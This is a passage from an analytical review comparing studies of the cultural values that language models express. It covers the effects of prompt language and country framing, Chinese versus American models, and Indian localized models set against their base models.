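English framing may also elicit an outsider's view of a culture, because models may have learned about other cultures largely from English text. Kharchenko and colleagues suggest this in a 2024 study that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté summarise. Some answers in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's own study fit this suspicion. When asked about an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described running bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade".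 Such answers can raise the correlation with the Netherlands or Russia even though they are caricatures.

### Whether better language skills help

If the weak effect of language were due to models' poor command of it, models with stronger multilingual ability should do better. Rystrøm and colleagues tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with nine models from three families: Google's Gemma, OLMo from the research institute AI2, and OpenAI's GPT turbo series. They never named a country, because real users seldom do, and instead treated a prompt in Danish as coming from a Danish user.

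The table shows the coefficient for language ability in their regression. A positive coefficient means that the more capable models in a family were also closer to the speakers' opinions.

| Model family | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| OLMo | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| OpenAI | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.24 | −0.30 |

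All the Gemma coefficients are statistically significant. However, as the OpenAI models' language skills improved, their alignment did not improve in Danish or Dutch, and it worsened in English and Portuguese. Better language skills therefore do not guarantee closer alignment.

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that skill in a language may raise alignment mainly up to a threshold. A weak model needs some Danish to understand the task, and its alignment rises as it learns. Beyond that point, other influences, such as the preferences of the developers and of the people who rate answers, may matter more. This would explain why the small open models gained most. But with nine models in three families, each slope is based on only a few points, and successive OpenAI models differ in much more than their skill in Portuguese.

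Self-consistency was a better predictor of alignment. Its coefficient was between 0.41 and 0.72, depending on the language, so an increase of 0.1 in a model's self-consistency was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.07 in alignment. The models were less consistent than human samples in every language, and the gap was larger outside English.

A further regression asks whether the answers in each language are closer to American opinion or to local opinion. In simplified form it is

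alignment = b(model, language) + u(model, language) · US

where US is 1 if the comparison is with Americans and 0 if it is with people from the countries where the language is native. A positive u means that the model is closer to Americans. In Portuguese, u was positive for all nine models. In Danish it was positive for only one, and in Dutch for none. The English result was also positive throughout, which here means closer to Americans than to people in other English-speaking countries, such as Kenya and Britain.

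The researchers' explanation is that Danish and Dutch text comes mostly from one country each and so has more uniform values, while Portuguese text mixes Brazil and Portugal. A simpler possible explanation is that the models already lean toward northern Europe, as several of Tao and colleagues' GPT models did in English. Such a model would match Danes better than Americans in any language. The test compares two populations within a single language, so it can't show whether switching from English to Danish brought the answers closer to Danes. Japanese or Swahili would better test the explanation offered by Rystrøm and colleagues, who recommend trying such languages.

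### The more favourable result

Liu and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 144 WVS questions. They chose ten countries where the WVS used only one language, so that every respondent had answered the same version. They didn't ask for the model's own answer. They asked it to estimate how people would answer, as a percentage for each option, and compared this with the real percentages using the Wasserstein distance W. If a question has N options, the score for that question is

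A = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and the overall score is the average over all the questions. Suppose that 60% of a country's people call family "very important" and 40% "rather important", while the model estimates 50% for each. A tenth of the answers would have to move by one step, so W is 0.1. With four options, the score is 1 − 0.1/3, or 0.967.

The table shows the average score of the eight models for each country.

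| Country | English, no country | Local language, no country | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.859 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| South Korea | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.864 |
| Russia | 0.859 | 0.877 | 0.885 |
| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.840 |
| Brazil | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.879 |
| Argentina | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.878 |
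| Chile | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| Uruguay | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.873 |

Prompting in the local language alone raised the average score for all ten countries, and the rise was statistically significant for all but South Korea and the three Spanish-speaking countries. Adding the local language to country framing usually improved the score further. Across all models, countries and methods, using the local language helped in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly reliable, but the gains are small. The average gain was 0.015, which moves the estimated answers to a ten-point question about 0.14 points closer to the real ones.

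One existing method gives the model five examples of how people in the country actually answered other questions. In eight of the ten countries, giving these examples in English raised the average score more than using the local language alone, so the claim that language works better than existing methods is too strong. The examples do require survey data from the country, which a developer may not have. Adding the local language to the examples generally helped.

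Liu and colleagues report these gains only for the country whose language they used, and don't report whether Chinese prompts, for example, also brought the estimates closer to Vietnamese or German opinion. This is a serious omission given the results for Arabic and Turkish in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's data. The study shows that answers moved toward the local population, but not that they moved toward it more than toward others.

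### Why the studies disagree

All the researchers found that changing the prompt's language changes the answers. They disagree about how much closer it brings the answers to those of the language's speakers, and about how it compares with country framing. The table compares the average gains over the English baseline. For Liu and colleagues, the table covers all the countries except Russia.

| Study | Score | Language alone | Framing in English | Both |
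|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigouts Terryn and Bulté | Correlation | +0.09 | +0.17 | +0.19 |
| Liu and colleagues | Similarity of distributions | +0.015 | +0.013 | +0.025 |

The two scores have different units, so only the proportions within each row are comparable. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study, framing helped about twice as much as language, and combining them helped little more than framing alone. Liu and colleagues found that language and framing helped about equally, and that the gain from combining them was almost the sum of their separate gains.

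The choice of countries doesn't explain this, because the results differ even for the five countries that both studies included (Brazil, China, Germany, Japan and Russia). For these five, changing the prompt language raised Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's correlations by only 0.02 on average, and lowered them for Germany and Russia. In the other study, all five gained.

The task is a more likely reason. A model asked to estimate how "humans" will answer must infer which humans the researcher means, and a question in Vietnamese is a strong hint. Liu and colleagues may therefore have measured how well models use language to identify a population whose opinions they can partly predict. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked for one answer from a human point of view, which is closer to what a user would see. A localized model could do well on the first task but express quite different values on the second.

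The scores also measure different things. A correlation over 23 questions doesn't change if all the answers shift up or down by the same amount, but the Wasserstein score does. The Wasserstein score also depends on how spread out the estimated answers are, so it could rise if German prompts led a model to estimate a more realistic amount of disagreement among people, even if its average answers stayed the same. The questions differed too. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté kept only those with clear variation between countries for their correlations, while Liu and colleagues kept 144 on a wide range of subjects.

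The choice of model explains another part of the difference. Over the same nine countries, DeepSeek-V3 gained 0.036 from language and 0.027 from framing. GPT-5 gained only 0.007 from language and 0.021 from framing, so its results are much closer to Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's. But Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also tested a slightly different version of DeepSeek-V3 and found that framing worked better than language, so the model can't be the only reason. GPT-5, the newest model in these experiments, came out in August 2025, and the relative effects of language and framing may have changed again since.

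Earlier studies that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté review had equally mixed results. Cao and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT generally matched a country's values better when prompted in that country's language. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) compared Arabic and English prompts for Egypt and the United States and found no consistent improvement. Kharchenko and colleagues tested five models in more than 30 languages. Prompt language produced a significant match with human scores only for GPT-4o, and only on individualism in widely used languages.

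### How large the effect is

In Liu and colleagues' figures, changing only the prompt's language raised scores by between 0.001 (Uruguay) and 0.028 (Vietnam) on a scale from 0 to 1. On a ten-point question, the largest gain would bring the answers about a quarter of a point closer to the population's. DeepSeek-R1's English scores, with no country named, ranged from 0.786 for Egypt to 0.897 for the United States, a gap about four times the gain in Vietnam.

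In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's correlations, the effect of language alone ranges from −0.07 for Russia to +0.28 for India. The gains were largest for India, Turkey, Egypt, Iran and China, the countries whose people the models matched worst in English. The match for Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had little room to improve. It is therefore reasonable to expect a small gain on average, a moderate one for some non-Western countries, and sometimes none.

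Localized models should be judged against these figures. If researchers tested an Indian model in Hindi and its foreign base model in English, a gain of 0.28 could come entirely from the language. They need to test both models in both languages, with and without naming India in the prompt. A developer who claims that local training has added Indian values should also show that the localized model beats its base model when the base model is prompted in Hindi and told to answer as an Indian, since both changes take almost no effort.

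## Comparisons of models made in different countries

If models take on the values of the country where they are made, Chinese models should express Chinese values. Chinese companies train their own large models, and the government requires these models to embed "socialist core values". *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang et al.) compares Chinese and American models with people from both countries.

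### Ten Chinese and ten American models

The ten American models came from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The ten Chinese models included DeepSeek-V3, Baidu's Ernie 4.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. All twenty answered two questionnaires.

The first consisted of 19 WVS items on how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are, rated from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The second was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, whose 36 statements cover care, equality, proportionality (rewards according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. One statement is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country".

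Each model answered in English and in Chinese. In each language it answered as a Chinese person, as an American and with no nationality specified. The researchers ran each of these six combinations 20 times and averaged the ratings. They compared the results with WVS answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents, and with answers to the moral questionnaire from 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents.

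Haslett and colleagues scored each model by the cosine similarity between its standardized ratings and each respondent's. This measure does not depend on how permissive a model is overall.

In the main analysis, the prompts mentioned no nationality. The researchers compared Chinese respondents with the models' Chinese answers and American respondents with their English ones, which should have favoured a match with each population. They then fitted the regression

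similarity = b₀ + b₁·N + b₂·M + b₃·N·M

where N is ½ for a Chinese respondent and −½ for an American one, and M is ½ for a Chinese model and −½ for an American one. With this coding, b₁ is the models' average similarity to Chinese respondents minus their average similarity to Americans. On the WVS items it was −0.30. That is a large gap, since the average similarity in the study's analysis of language and nationality was 0.43.

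The coefficient b₃ shows how much the gap depends on where the model was made. It was 0.03, which gives these gaps:

- Chinese models: −0.30 + 0.03/2 = −0.285
- American models: −0.30 − 0.03/2 = −0.315

Chinese models also answered more like Americans, and their gap was only about a tenth smaller than that of American models. On the moral questionnaire, the two groups' gaps didn't differ detectably.

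The moral questionnaire is a weaker test than the WVS items. The average of the Chinese respondents' ratings on it was slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese people's. One possible reason is that the Americans agreed more with one another, so almost any sensible set of ratings would match them better. That can't explain the whole result, because each of the 20 models tilted toward Americans much more than the Chinese average did. On the WVS items, the Chinese average was closer to Chinese respondents, as expected.

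Refusals also limit the WVS result. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5 each declined at least one item, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 runs, so the main WVS analysis covers only 15 models. More models answered when told to be Chinese or American, and that analysis leaves out only GPT-4, DeepSeek-V2 and Yi-34B. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 have no WVS score in either analysis, so the claim that all 20 models answer more like Americans holds for the moral questionnaire but can cover at most 18 models for the WVS.

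### Language, nationality and the items behind the result

Haslett and colleagues used a second regression to test whether similarity rises when the prompt's language, the nationality given to the model, or the model's country of origin matches the respondent's nationality. The table shows the average rise.

| What matches the respondent | WVS items | Moral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | 0.042 | 0.017 |
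| Nationality given in the prompt | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| Model's country of origin | 0.008 | 0.004 |

Switching from English to Chinese creates a match with Chinese respondents and removes one with Americans, so it narrows the gap between the two populations by twice the effect of a single match. On the WVS items, this is 2 × 0.042 = 0.084. Replacing an American nationality with a Chinese one narrows the gap by 0.076, and replacing an American model with a Chinese one by only 0.016. The researchers describe the American lean as "only slightly mitigated" by all three. This is fair for the model's origin but slightly understates the effects of language and nationality, which together would narrow the gap by about 0.16 if they add up.

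Chinese models were slightly better than American ones at answering as Chinese people on the moral questionnaire. On the WVS items, however, telling a model that it was Chinese helped American models slightly more than Chinese ones.

The researchers removed items one at a time (or, for the moral questionnaire, one dimension at a time) and recalculated the gap to see which ones produced the American lean. In this analysis, the full gap on the WVS items was 0.278. Removing the item on homosexuality narrowed it by 0.028, corporal punishment by 0.025, casual sex by 0.019 and wrongly claiming government benefits by 0.018. Abortion and divorce had smaller effects. Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than the Americans and the models did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming benefits more justifiable. Each item accounts for at most about a tenth of the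 gap, so the result doesn't depend on any single question.

Chinese models also rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable, on average, than American models did, although people in China consider it less justifiable than Americans do.

On the moral questionnaire, only the care items contributed to the lean. Removing them narrowed the gap by 0.056, about a third of the total. Americans and models rated these items higher than any others, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. Haslett and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless, a standard goal in both countries, pushes them toward high ratings for care. This explanation is plausible but untested, and they acknowledge it may not explain the WVS answers.

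"American" is also relative here, because the study includes only two populations. A model that answered like a Swede would probably score closer to Americans than to Chinese people. The 19 WVS items concern personal morality, so they barely measure the political values that the Chinese government most wants its models to express.

### Evidence that origin matters

Researchers at the University of Osijek in Croatia reached a seemingly different conclusion in *Mirroring Cultural Dominance* (2025), in the journal *Societies*. They put the first 45 WVS questions to ChatGPT 4o, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, YaLM from the Russian company Yandex, and Jais from the United Arab Emirates. They describe the American model as the most liberal, followed by the Chinese, Russian and Emirati ones, and conclude that the answers reflect the societies the models come from.

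Their own distances give little support to this. For each model, they ranked 56 countries by how close the country's average respondent was to the model. The table shows the ranks of five of these countries, with 1 the closest.

| Country | ChatGPT (US) | Qwen (China) | YaLM (Russia) | Jais (UAE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| China | 34 | 31 | 43 | 34 |
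| Russia | 30 | 30 | 16 | 36 |
| Libya | 53 | 52 | 54 | 51 |

Each of the four models was closest in its values to either the United States or Germany. China was equally distant from Qwen, a Chinese model, and ChatGPT, with a distance of 2.44 for both. Jais was developed in the United Arab Emirates, but the data contained no respondents from that country, and Libya was the only Arab country left after the researchers removed incomplete questionnaires. Libya ranked almost as low for Jais as for the other models.

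YaLM is the exception. Russia ranked much higher for YaLM than for the other models, as did Ukraine, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. Three-quarters of YaLM's training text was Russian, so this may be a real effect of local data. But the researchers also questioned each model in a different language, and only YaLM in Russian. YaLM also declined four questions, including whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples. If it would have given a liberal answer to that question, leaving it out made YaLM look closer to Russia.

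The conclusion that origin matters therefore depends heavily on refusals. Jais did not answer 12 of the 45 questions. When asked about homosexuality, it returned an error message about "banned words", which suggests a filter in front of the model. Such a filter is a local feature that users in the Emirates would notice, but it reveals what the company doesn't want the model to discuss, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the refusals came from the training text or from some other mechanism.

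The researchers also interviewed each model only once, so they cannot separate differences between models from random variation. They changed the questions about unwelcome neighbours to ask whether neighbours of another race, for example, "bother people", and a model that answers yes may be describing other people's prejudice.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, report a clearer difference between Chinese and American models. They tested Baidu's Ernie and ChatGLM2 from China, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro from the United States. They used GPT-3.5 to generate moral scenarios from negative words in a Chinese dictionary of moral terms, and kept 472. Each scenario has two choices, and each choice follows one or two moral principles. The models answered in Chinese, rated how certain they were of each choice, and then defended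 their choices in debates with one another.

The Chinese models leaned toward collectivist principles and the American ones toward individualist principles. The Chinese models were also less decisive, which makes this difference hard to interpret. In a preliminary test, the researchers asked whether each dictionary word described something moral, and then whether its negation did. GPT-3.5's two answers were consistent for 84% of the words and Gemini's for 68%, compared with 58% for ChatGLM and 53% for Ernie. ChatGLM2 had only 6 billion parameters. A weak model that often misreads a dilemma could rank the principles differently even if its values were the same.

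The study's human sample also makes the result harder to interpret. The American models' choices closely resembled those of the 30 Chinese university students who made up the sample. Taken at face value, this means that the American models matched Chinese people better than the Chinese models did. According to Haslett and colleagues, the study treats these students as a stand-in for Western opinion, on the assumption that young, educated people are more individualist. The study has no older Chinese sample or American sample with which to check this assumption. The sample is also very small. If half of the students choose an option, the standard error of that share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points.

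Models from 2023 may really have differed in how individualist or collectivist their answers were. But four models, two of them weak in the test language, are not enough evidence to attribute that difference to country of origin.

Gertsen (2026), in *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ*, reports a Russian study in which GigaChat and YandexGPT, whose makers do the final training in Russia, reproduced the domestic context more accurately. But knowing a country's context is different from expressing its values. Gertsen also reports that the language of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did.

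In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu gave 260 WVS items to GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers grouped more by language than by model, so GPT and DeepSeek answering in the same language would tend to resemble each other more than either resembles itself in another language. This agrees with the small effect of origin in the Chinese–American comparison.

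### Comparisons across more models and countries

The evaluation by Sukiennik and colleagues, who had models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 20 countries, also included five American and five Chinese models. They noticed that the models gave similar, middling answers for every country. A country with average scores would therefore look well matched even if a model knew nothing about it. To correct for this they used the ratio

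R = (country's distance from the average of all countries) / (model's distance from the country)

If both distances are calculated in the same way, a model that always gave the world average would score 1 for every country. The United States scored 1.99 across all ten models, so their answers were about half as far from the American scores as the world average is. China scored 0.87, so the models' answers were farther from the Chinese scores than the world average is.

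Chinese models matched American culture better than American models did, whether the prompts were in English or Chinese. The American models matched the United States better when prompted in English and China better when prompted in Chinese, while the Chinese models showed the opposite pattern. Sukiennik and colleagues conclude that Chinese models need not cause worry about imposing misaligned values, because they align so well with the United States. That might reassure American users, but probably not Chinese or Egyptian users.

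The figures call for some caution because they compare absolute Hofstede scores, which depend on unreported constants, and because every prompt gave the model a role to play.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reports by far the largest comparison. The researchers gave 242 WVS items to 106 models in 625 contexts, about 150,000 queries per model. They converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 human respondents, into scores on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition and self-direction.

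The models came from different countries but clustered at the edge of the human range. The greatest distance between any two national populations was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. Nearly all of the distance between models and countries came from differences in average values rather than in spread. The models did vary less than people, though, and 11 of 21 representative models gave a narrower range of answers than any national population did.

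Most of the leading models scored high on stimulation (a liking for novelty and challenge), and many also scored high on self-direction. They came closest to a type that Zhang and colleagues call the "Dynamic Challenger", which includes only about 10% of the human respondents. The smaller open models varied more.

This is good evidence that the leading models share some tendencies that few people have. It is weaker evidence about how models from different countries compare, because the main results don't group the models by where they were made. The prompts were mostly in English, and differences in values between Chinese and American models might show up only in Chinese. The scores also depend on the researchers' decisions about which WVS answers express which of Schwartz's values.

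In June 2026, *The Economist* gave the WVS questionnaire to 25 of the newest models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and placed them on the cultural map. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that all but one were in the self-expression half. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were further along that axis than Sweden, the most extreme country. None of the models reflected the values of Latin American or African countries.

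On the other axis, DeepSeek was the most secular model, and the GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country, according to Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*. The Economist tested the models in English, so the Chinese models might have scored differently with Chinese prompts. But Mediafax's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică vizibilă* also reports that many Chinese models give progressive answers on civil rights and same-sex marriage, though they avoid subjects sensitive in Beijing.

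The models were not grouped by country on the map. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor writing on his blog, points out that the Gemini and Qwen models were close together. GPT-4o was also close to DeepSeek R1, while R1 was far from DeepSeek's own V4 Flash. This is one person's reading of the map, and small changes in a prompt can move some models a long way on it. Still, if two models from the same Chinese company can be further apart than a Chinese and an American one, country of origin is a poor predictor of a model's position.

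Smith School of Business's *the culture clash with AI bots* describes a study of models from February 2025. In that study, Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek, which were made in three different countries, all strongly emphasized following rules, while other models put more emphasis on independent thought and action.

Talkie, a model trained only on texts published before 1931, was the only model outside the self-expression half of *The Economist*'s map. It was more conservative and less secular than the others, though still less traditional than the Latin American and African countries. This suggests that sufficiently different training text can considerably change the values a model expresses. Present-day Chinese and American models probably share much more of their training text with each other than either group shares with Talkie.

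### What a comparison by origin cannot show

Chinese and American models differ in more than their country of origin. Their developers choose different training text, build models of different sizes at different times, and use different methods to train them how to respond. Any of these differences could explain why two models give different answers, and two models may give similar answers because the effects of some differences cancel out.

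Sukiennik and colleagues' comparison of Chinese and American models is largely a comparison of Alibaba with OpenAI, because three of the five Chinese models they tested were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and three of the five American ones came from OpenAI.

The distances that Zhang and colleagues list for 22 models show that a simple average can be misleading. The table averages the distances of the eleven American and eleven Chinese models from the mean of all human respondents.

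| Models | American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as closed-source | 1.00 (9 models) | 0.80 (3 models) |
| Listed as open-source | 0.79 (2 models) | 0.74 (8 models) |
| All | 0.96 (11 models) | 0.76 (11 models) |

Among open models, those from different countries are almost equally close to the human mean in their values. The Chinese models look clearly closer overall, largely because most of them are small open models, which are closer to the mean whichever country they come from.

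The difference among the closed models depends on two extreme models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the greatest distance of any model, 1.51, and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had the smallest in its group, 0.54. Without these two, the averages are 0.94 for the American models and 0.93 for the Chinese ones. The differences between companies are much larger. The two Claude models average 0.63 and the six GPT models average 1.04.

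Statistical significance can mislead here. Haslett and colleagues calculated the similarity between every respondent and every model, which gave tens of thousands of pairs for the WVS items and very small standard errors. With thousands of respondents, it is easy to establish that a particular model answers more like Americans. But estimating the effect of a model's origin requires comparing models, and the main WVS analysis had only eight Chinese models and seven American ones. Models from the same company also tend to resemble each other. The coefficient of 0.03 is therefore less certain than its p-value suggests, and another selection of models might have produced no effect or a somewhat larger one.

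A developer does not necessarily design a model for the culture of its own country. A company that wants American customers, for example, has little reason to make its model express disapproval of casual sex. The lean of Qwen and DeepSeek toward American values is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a developer tried to make a model express Chinese values.

Jais is a better test of whether local training affects a model's values, because its makers built it for Arabic speakers. But only 29% of its training data was Arabic; 59% was English and the rest was computer code. The closeness of its values to those of Germany and the United States could mean that local training has little effect, or that Jais had too little of it. To tell which, researchers need to compare localized models with their own base models.

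## Localized models compared with the general models they build on

Comparing a localized model with its own base model is the strongest available test of localization, because the two have the same architecture, about the same size and the same original training text. If Sarvam-M answers a values question differently from the Mistral model it came from, the most likely cause is the additional training Sarvam-M received. Qwen and GPT differ in more ways, so comparing them can't narrow down the causes nearly as far.

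The test also needs a second population, because further training may simply make a model answer more like people in general. If "home" is the country the model is for and "other" is a country chosen for contrast, the gain from local training is

gain = [Sim(local, home) − Sim(base, home)] − [Sim(local, other) − Sim(base, other)]

This is the localized model's Cultural Alignment Differential (CAD) minus its base model's. It is positive only if local training raised the model's similarity to its home country more than it raised its similarity to the other country.

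### Six Indian models and their bases

Agarwal and colleagues tested six Indian models and six general ones, which included the base models of four of the Indian models.

| Indian model | Parameters | Indian languages | Base model in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 24 billion | Hindi and 9 others | Mistral 3.1 |
| Krutrim-2 | 12 billion | Hindi and 21 others | None |
| Nanda | 10 billion | Hindi | None |
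| Aryabhatta | 8 billion | Hindi and 8 others | Gemma 7B |
| Airavata | 7 billion | Hindi | Llama 2 7B |
| Gajendra | 7 billion | Hindi | Llama 2 7B |

The other general models were Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Aya, a multilingual model. The table lists no base model for Krutrim-2 because an Indian company seems to have pretrained it from scratch. Nanda's full name, Llama-3-Nanda, suggests that it builds on Llama 3, which the researchers did not test.

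The four pairs do not fully isolate the effect of local training. Developers often start from a version of the base model without chat training, which can't reliably fill in a questionnaire, so the researchers used the chat versions instead. They argue that chat training teaches a model to follow instructions without adding facts, which is reasonable for tests of knowledge but less so for tests of values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites David Rozado's finding that chat models lean left politically while the same models without chat training are comparatively neutral. If an Indian team started from the version of Llama 2 without chat training, a difference between its model and Llama 2's chat version could come from Meta's chat training as easily as from the Indian data.

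### Distance from India on the cultural map

When the questions were in English and the prompt named no country, all six Indian models were further from India on the cultural map than the United States is, so none met the researchers' threshold for alignment.

None of the twelve models landed in the bottom left corner of the map, where India is, with any prompt. Aryabhatta's answers were about as traditional as Indians' but closer to those of Western countries on self-expression. Gajendra's were close to Indians' on self-expression but more secular. Agarwal and colleagues describe the traditional–secular axis as horizontal, although it is vertical on the published map. The error is harmless because swapping the axes changes no distances and leaves India in the bottom left.

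Sarvam-M was the only Indian model that came reasonably close to India, and with some prompts it was closer to India than the United States is. But its base model, Mistral 3.1, was closer still, so Sarvam-M's position probably comes from the base model. On the map, Sarvam-M was closer to the United States than to India with every prompt tried.

The finding that none of the six models matched India is more reliable than the ranking of any two of them. The researchers adjusted only the map prompts for models that followed instructions poorly, so a localized model and its base may have received different instructions for the map. Nguyen and Ahmad found that even a change of tone can move some models a long way on the map.

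### Indian and American opinion

On the 94 questions that divide Indians from Americans, asked in English with no country named, none of the six Indian models leaned significantly toward India. Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda leaned significantly toward the United States, and the other three were close to neutral. Sarvam-M's lean was 22% of the maximum possible, slightly more than Mistral 3.1's.

When asked how much of a danger Iran's government is to stability in the Middle East and world peace, Sarvam-M answered "great" 48% of the time and "moderate" 48% of the time. Americans answered similarly (51% and 37%), while 54% of Indians saw a small danger or none.

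Agarwal and colleagues also list each model's similarity to the two countries, and from these figures one can calculate the gain for each pair.

| Base → localized model | Similarity to India | Similarity to the US | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | −0.01 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | +0.13 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | +0.03 |
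| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | +0.04 |

These figures are more favorable to local training than the paper's conclusions are. All four localized models are closer to Indian opinion than their base models are. They are also closer to American opinion, but in three of the four pairs the similarity to Indian opinion rose more.

The average similarity between Indians and Americans on these opinion questions is 0.48. Four of the six models are more similar to Indian opinion than that: Gajendra, Aryabhatta, Airavata and Nanda (0.54). The paper's abstract says that an American respondent is a closer proxy for Indian values than any Indian model, which is true on the cultural map but not on the opinion questions.

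However, the gains may have little to do with India. The researchers averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options, so a model that always picks the first option gets an equal share for each. This even split, which random answers would also produce, can look like a match with a divided population such as India's.

Airavata's scores may reflect scattered answers rather than Indian values. Its similarity to both countries stays at 0.58 or 0.59 whether the questions are in English or Hindi and whether or not the prompt mentions India. It also does little better than guessing on a test of etiquette. Aryabhatta's large gain may be due to its low starting point. Its base model, Gemma, was less similar to either country than the two countries are to each other, so almost any change to its answers would have raised both scores. Distinguishing Indian values from scattered answers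 would require the score of a model that answers these 94 questions at random.

Sarvam-M and its base, Mistral 3.1, are the most informative pair because both are capable models. The gain is −0.01, so local training barely changed the tilt. The gain becomes positive when the prompt tells the models to answer as an average Indian (+0.03) or is written entirely in Hindi (+0.02). The two models therefore lean toward the United States about equally, and it's misleading to stress that Sarvam-M leans further.

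### Hindi prompts and country framing

Agarwal and colleagues also tried three alternatives to the default prompt on the opinion questions. On average, each moved the normalized CAD only slightly toward India.

| Prompt | Average change toward India |
|---|---|
| English, answering as an average Indian | 0.02 ± 0.03 |
| Question in Hindi, instructions in English | 0.04 ± 0.04 |
| Question and instructions in Hindi | 0.06 ± 0.05 |

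When prompted entirely in Hindi, two models leaned significantly toward India, Aryabhatta by 7% of the maximum and Gajendra by 4%. Both leans are small, and they are the only significant ones toward India in the study. Most of the models followed Hindi instructions so poorly that the researchers dropped the all-Hindi prompt from their other tests. Models that follow instructions poorly are likely to give more scattered answers, so these two leans are weak evidence of Indian values.

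On the cultural map, country framing moved the general models about 20% closer to India but the Indian models only 6%. The researchers suggest that regional training made the Indian models more rigid. That's possible, but a small model may also respond little to framing because it is bad at following instructions in general. Asking the questions in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer to India, but it also moved them closer to the United States, and the researchers consider the shift toward India a side effect of that.

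### Knowledge of Indian customs

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether models built for Indians know how people in India live, which they might even if their opinions are American. CulturalBench contains factual questions, such as which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey. The researchers used its 46 questions about India and 20 about the United States. Each NormAd question describes a scene, such as a dinner guest starting to eat with her left hand, and the model must judge whether the behavior was acceptable. The hardest version of the prompt names only the country, and the easiest states the rule the guest should have followed.

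The paper's methods section gives a total of 78 NormAd questions, 49 of them American, but its results section gives 71, 42 of them American. Both include 29 Indian questions, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the Indian scores.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after local training. Guessing would score 25% on CulturalBench and 33% on NormAd.

| Base → localized model | Facts about India | Facts about the US | Indian etiquette, country named | Indian etiquette, rule stated |
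|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 | 61 → 35 | 78 → 64 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 | 48 → 38 | 64 → 42 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 | 36 → 36 | 39 → 41 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 | 36 → 37 | 39 → 39 |

All twelve models, including the Indian ones, scored higher on facts about the United States than on facts about India. That result is hard to interpret because the American questions may be easier. Comparing a model with its base avoids this problem, since both answer the same questions. A narrower gap between the countries isn't necessarily progress. Aryabhatta's gap is 21 points, compared with 32 for its base, Gemma, but mostly because Aryabhatta does worse on American facts.

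The small changes in knowledge scores are weak evidence of a real difference. The paper marks Sarvam-M's fall from 81% to 79% as statistically significant, which is possible only if each of the 5,520 answers (46 questions, 120 times each) counts as an independent observation. The answers aren't independent, because a model that lacks a fact will usually get that question wrong all 120 times. With 46 questions, the standard error of a score near 80% is about 6 points. Aryabhatta's gain of 3 points and Airavata's loss of 5 are both smaller than that.

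Sarvam-M's 26-point loss on Indian etiquette is much larger. Its base model, Mistral, was the only model that did better on Indian etiquette than on American (61% against 56%) when the prompt named only the country, although the paper's text says every model did better on American norms. After local training, Sarvam-M judged it acceptable for a guest to pass the salt with only her left hand, which Mistral had correctly rejected.

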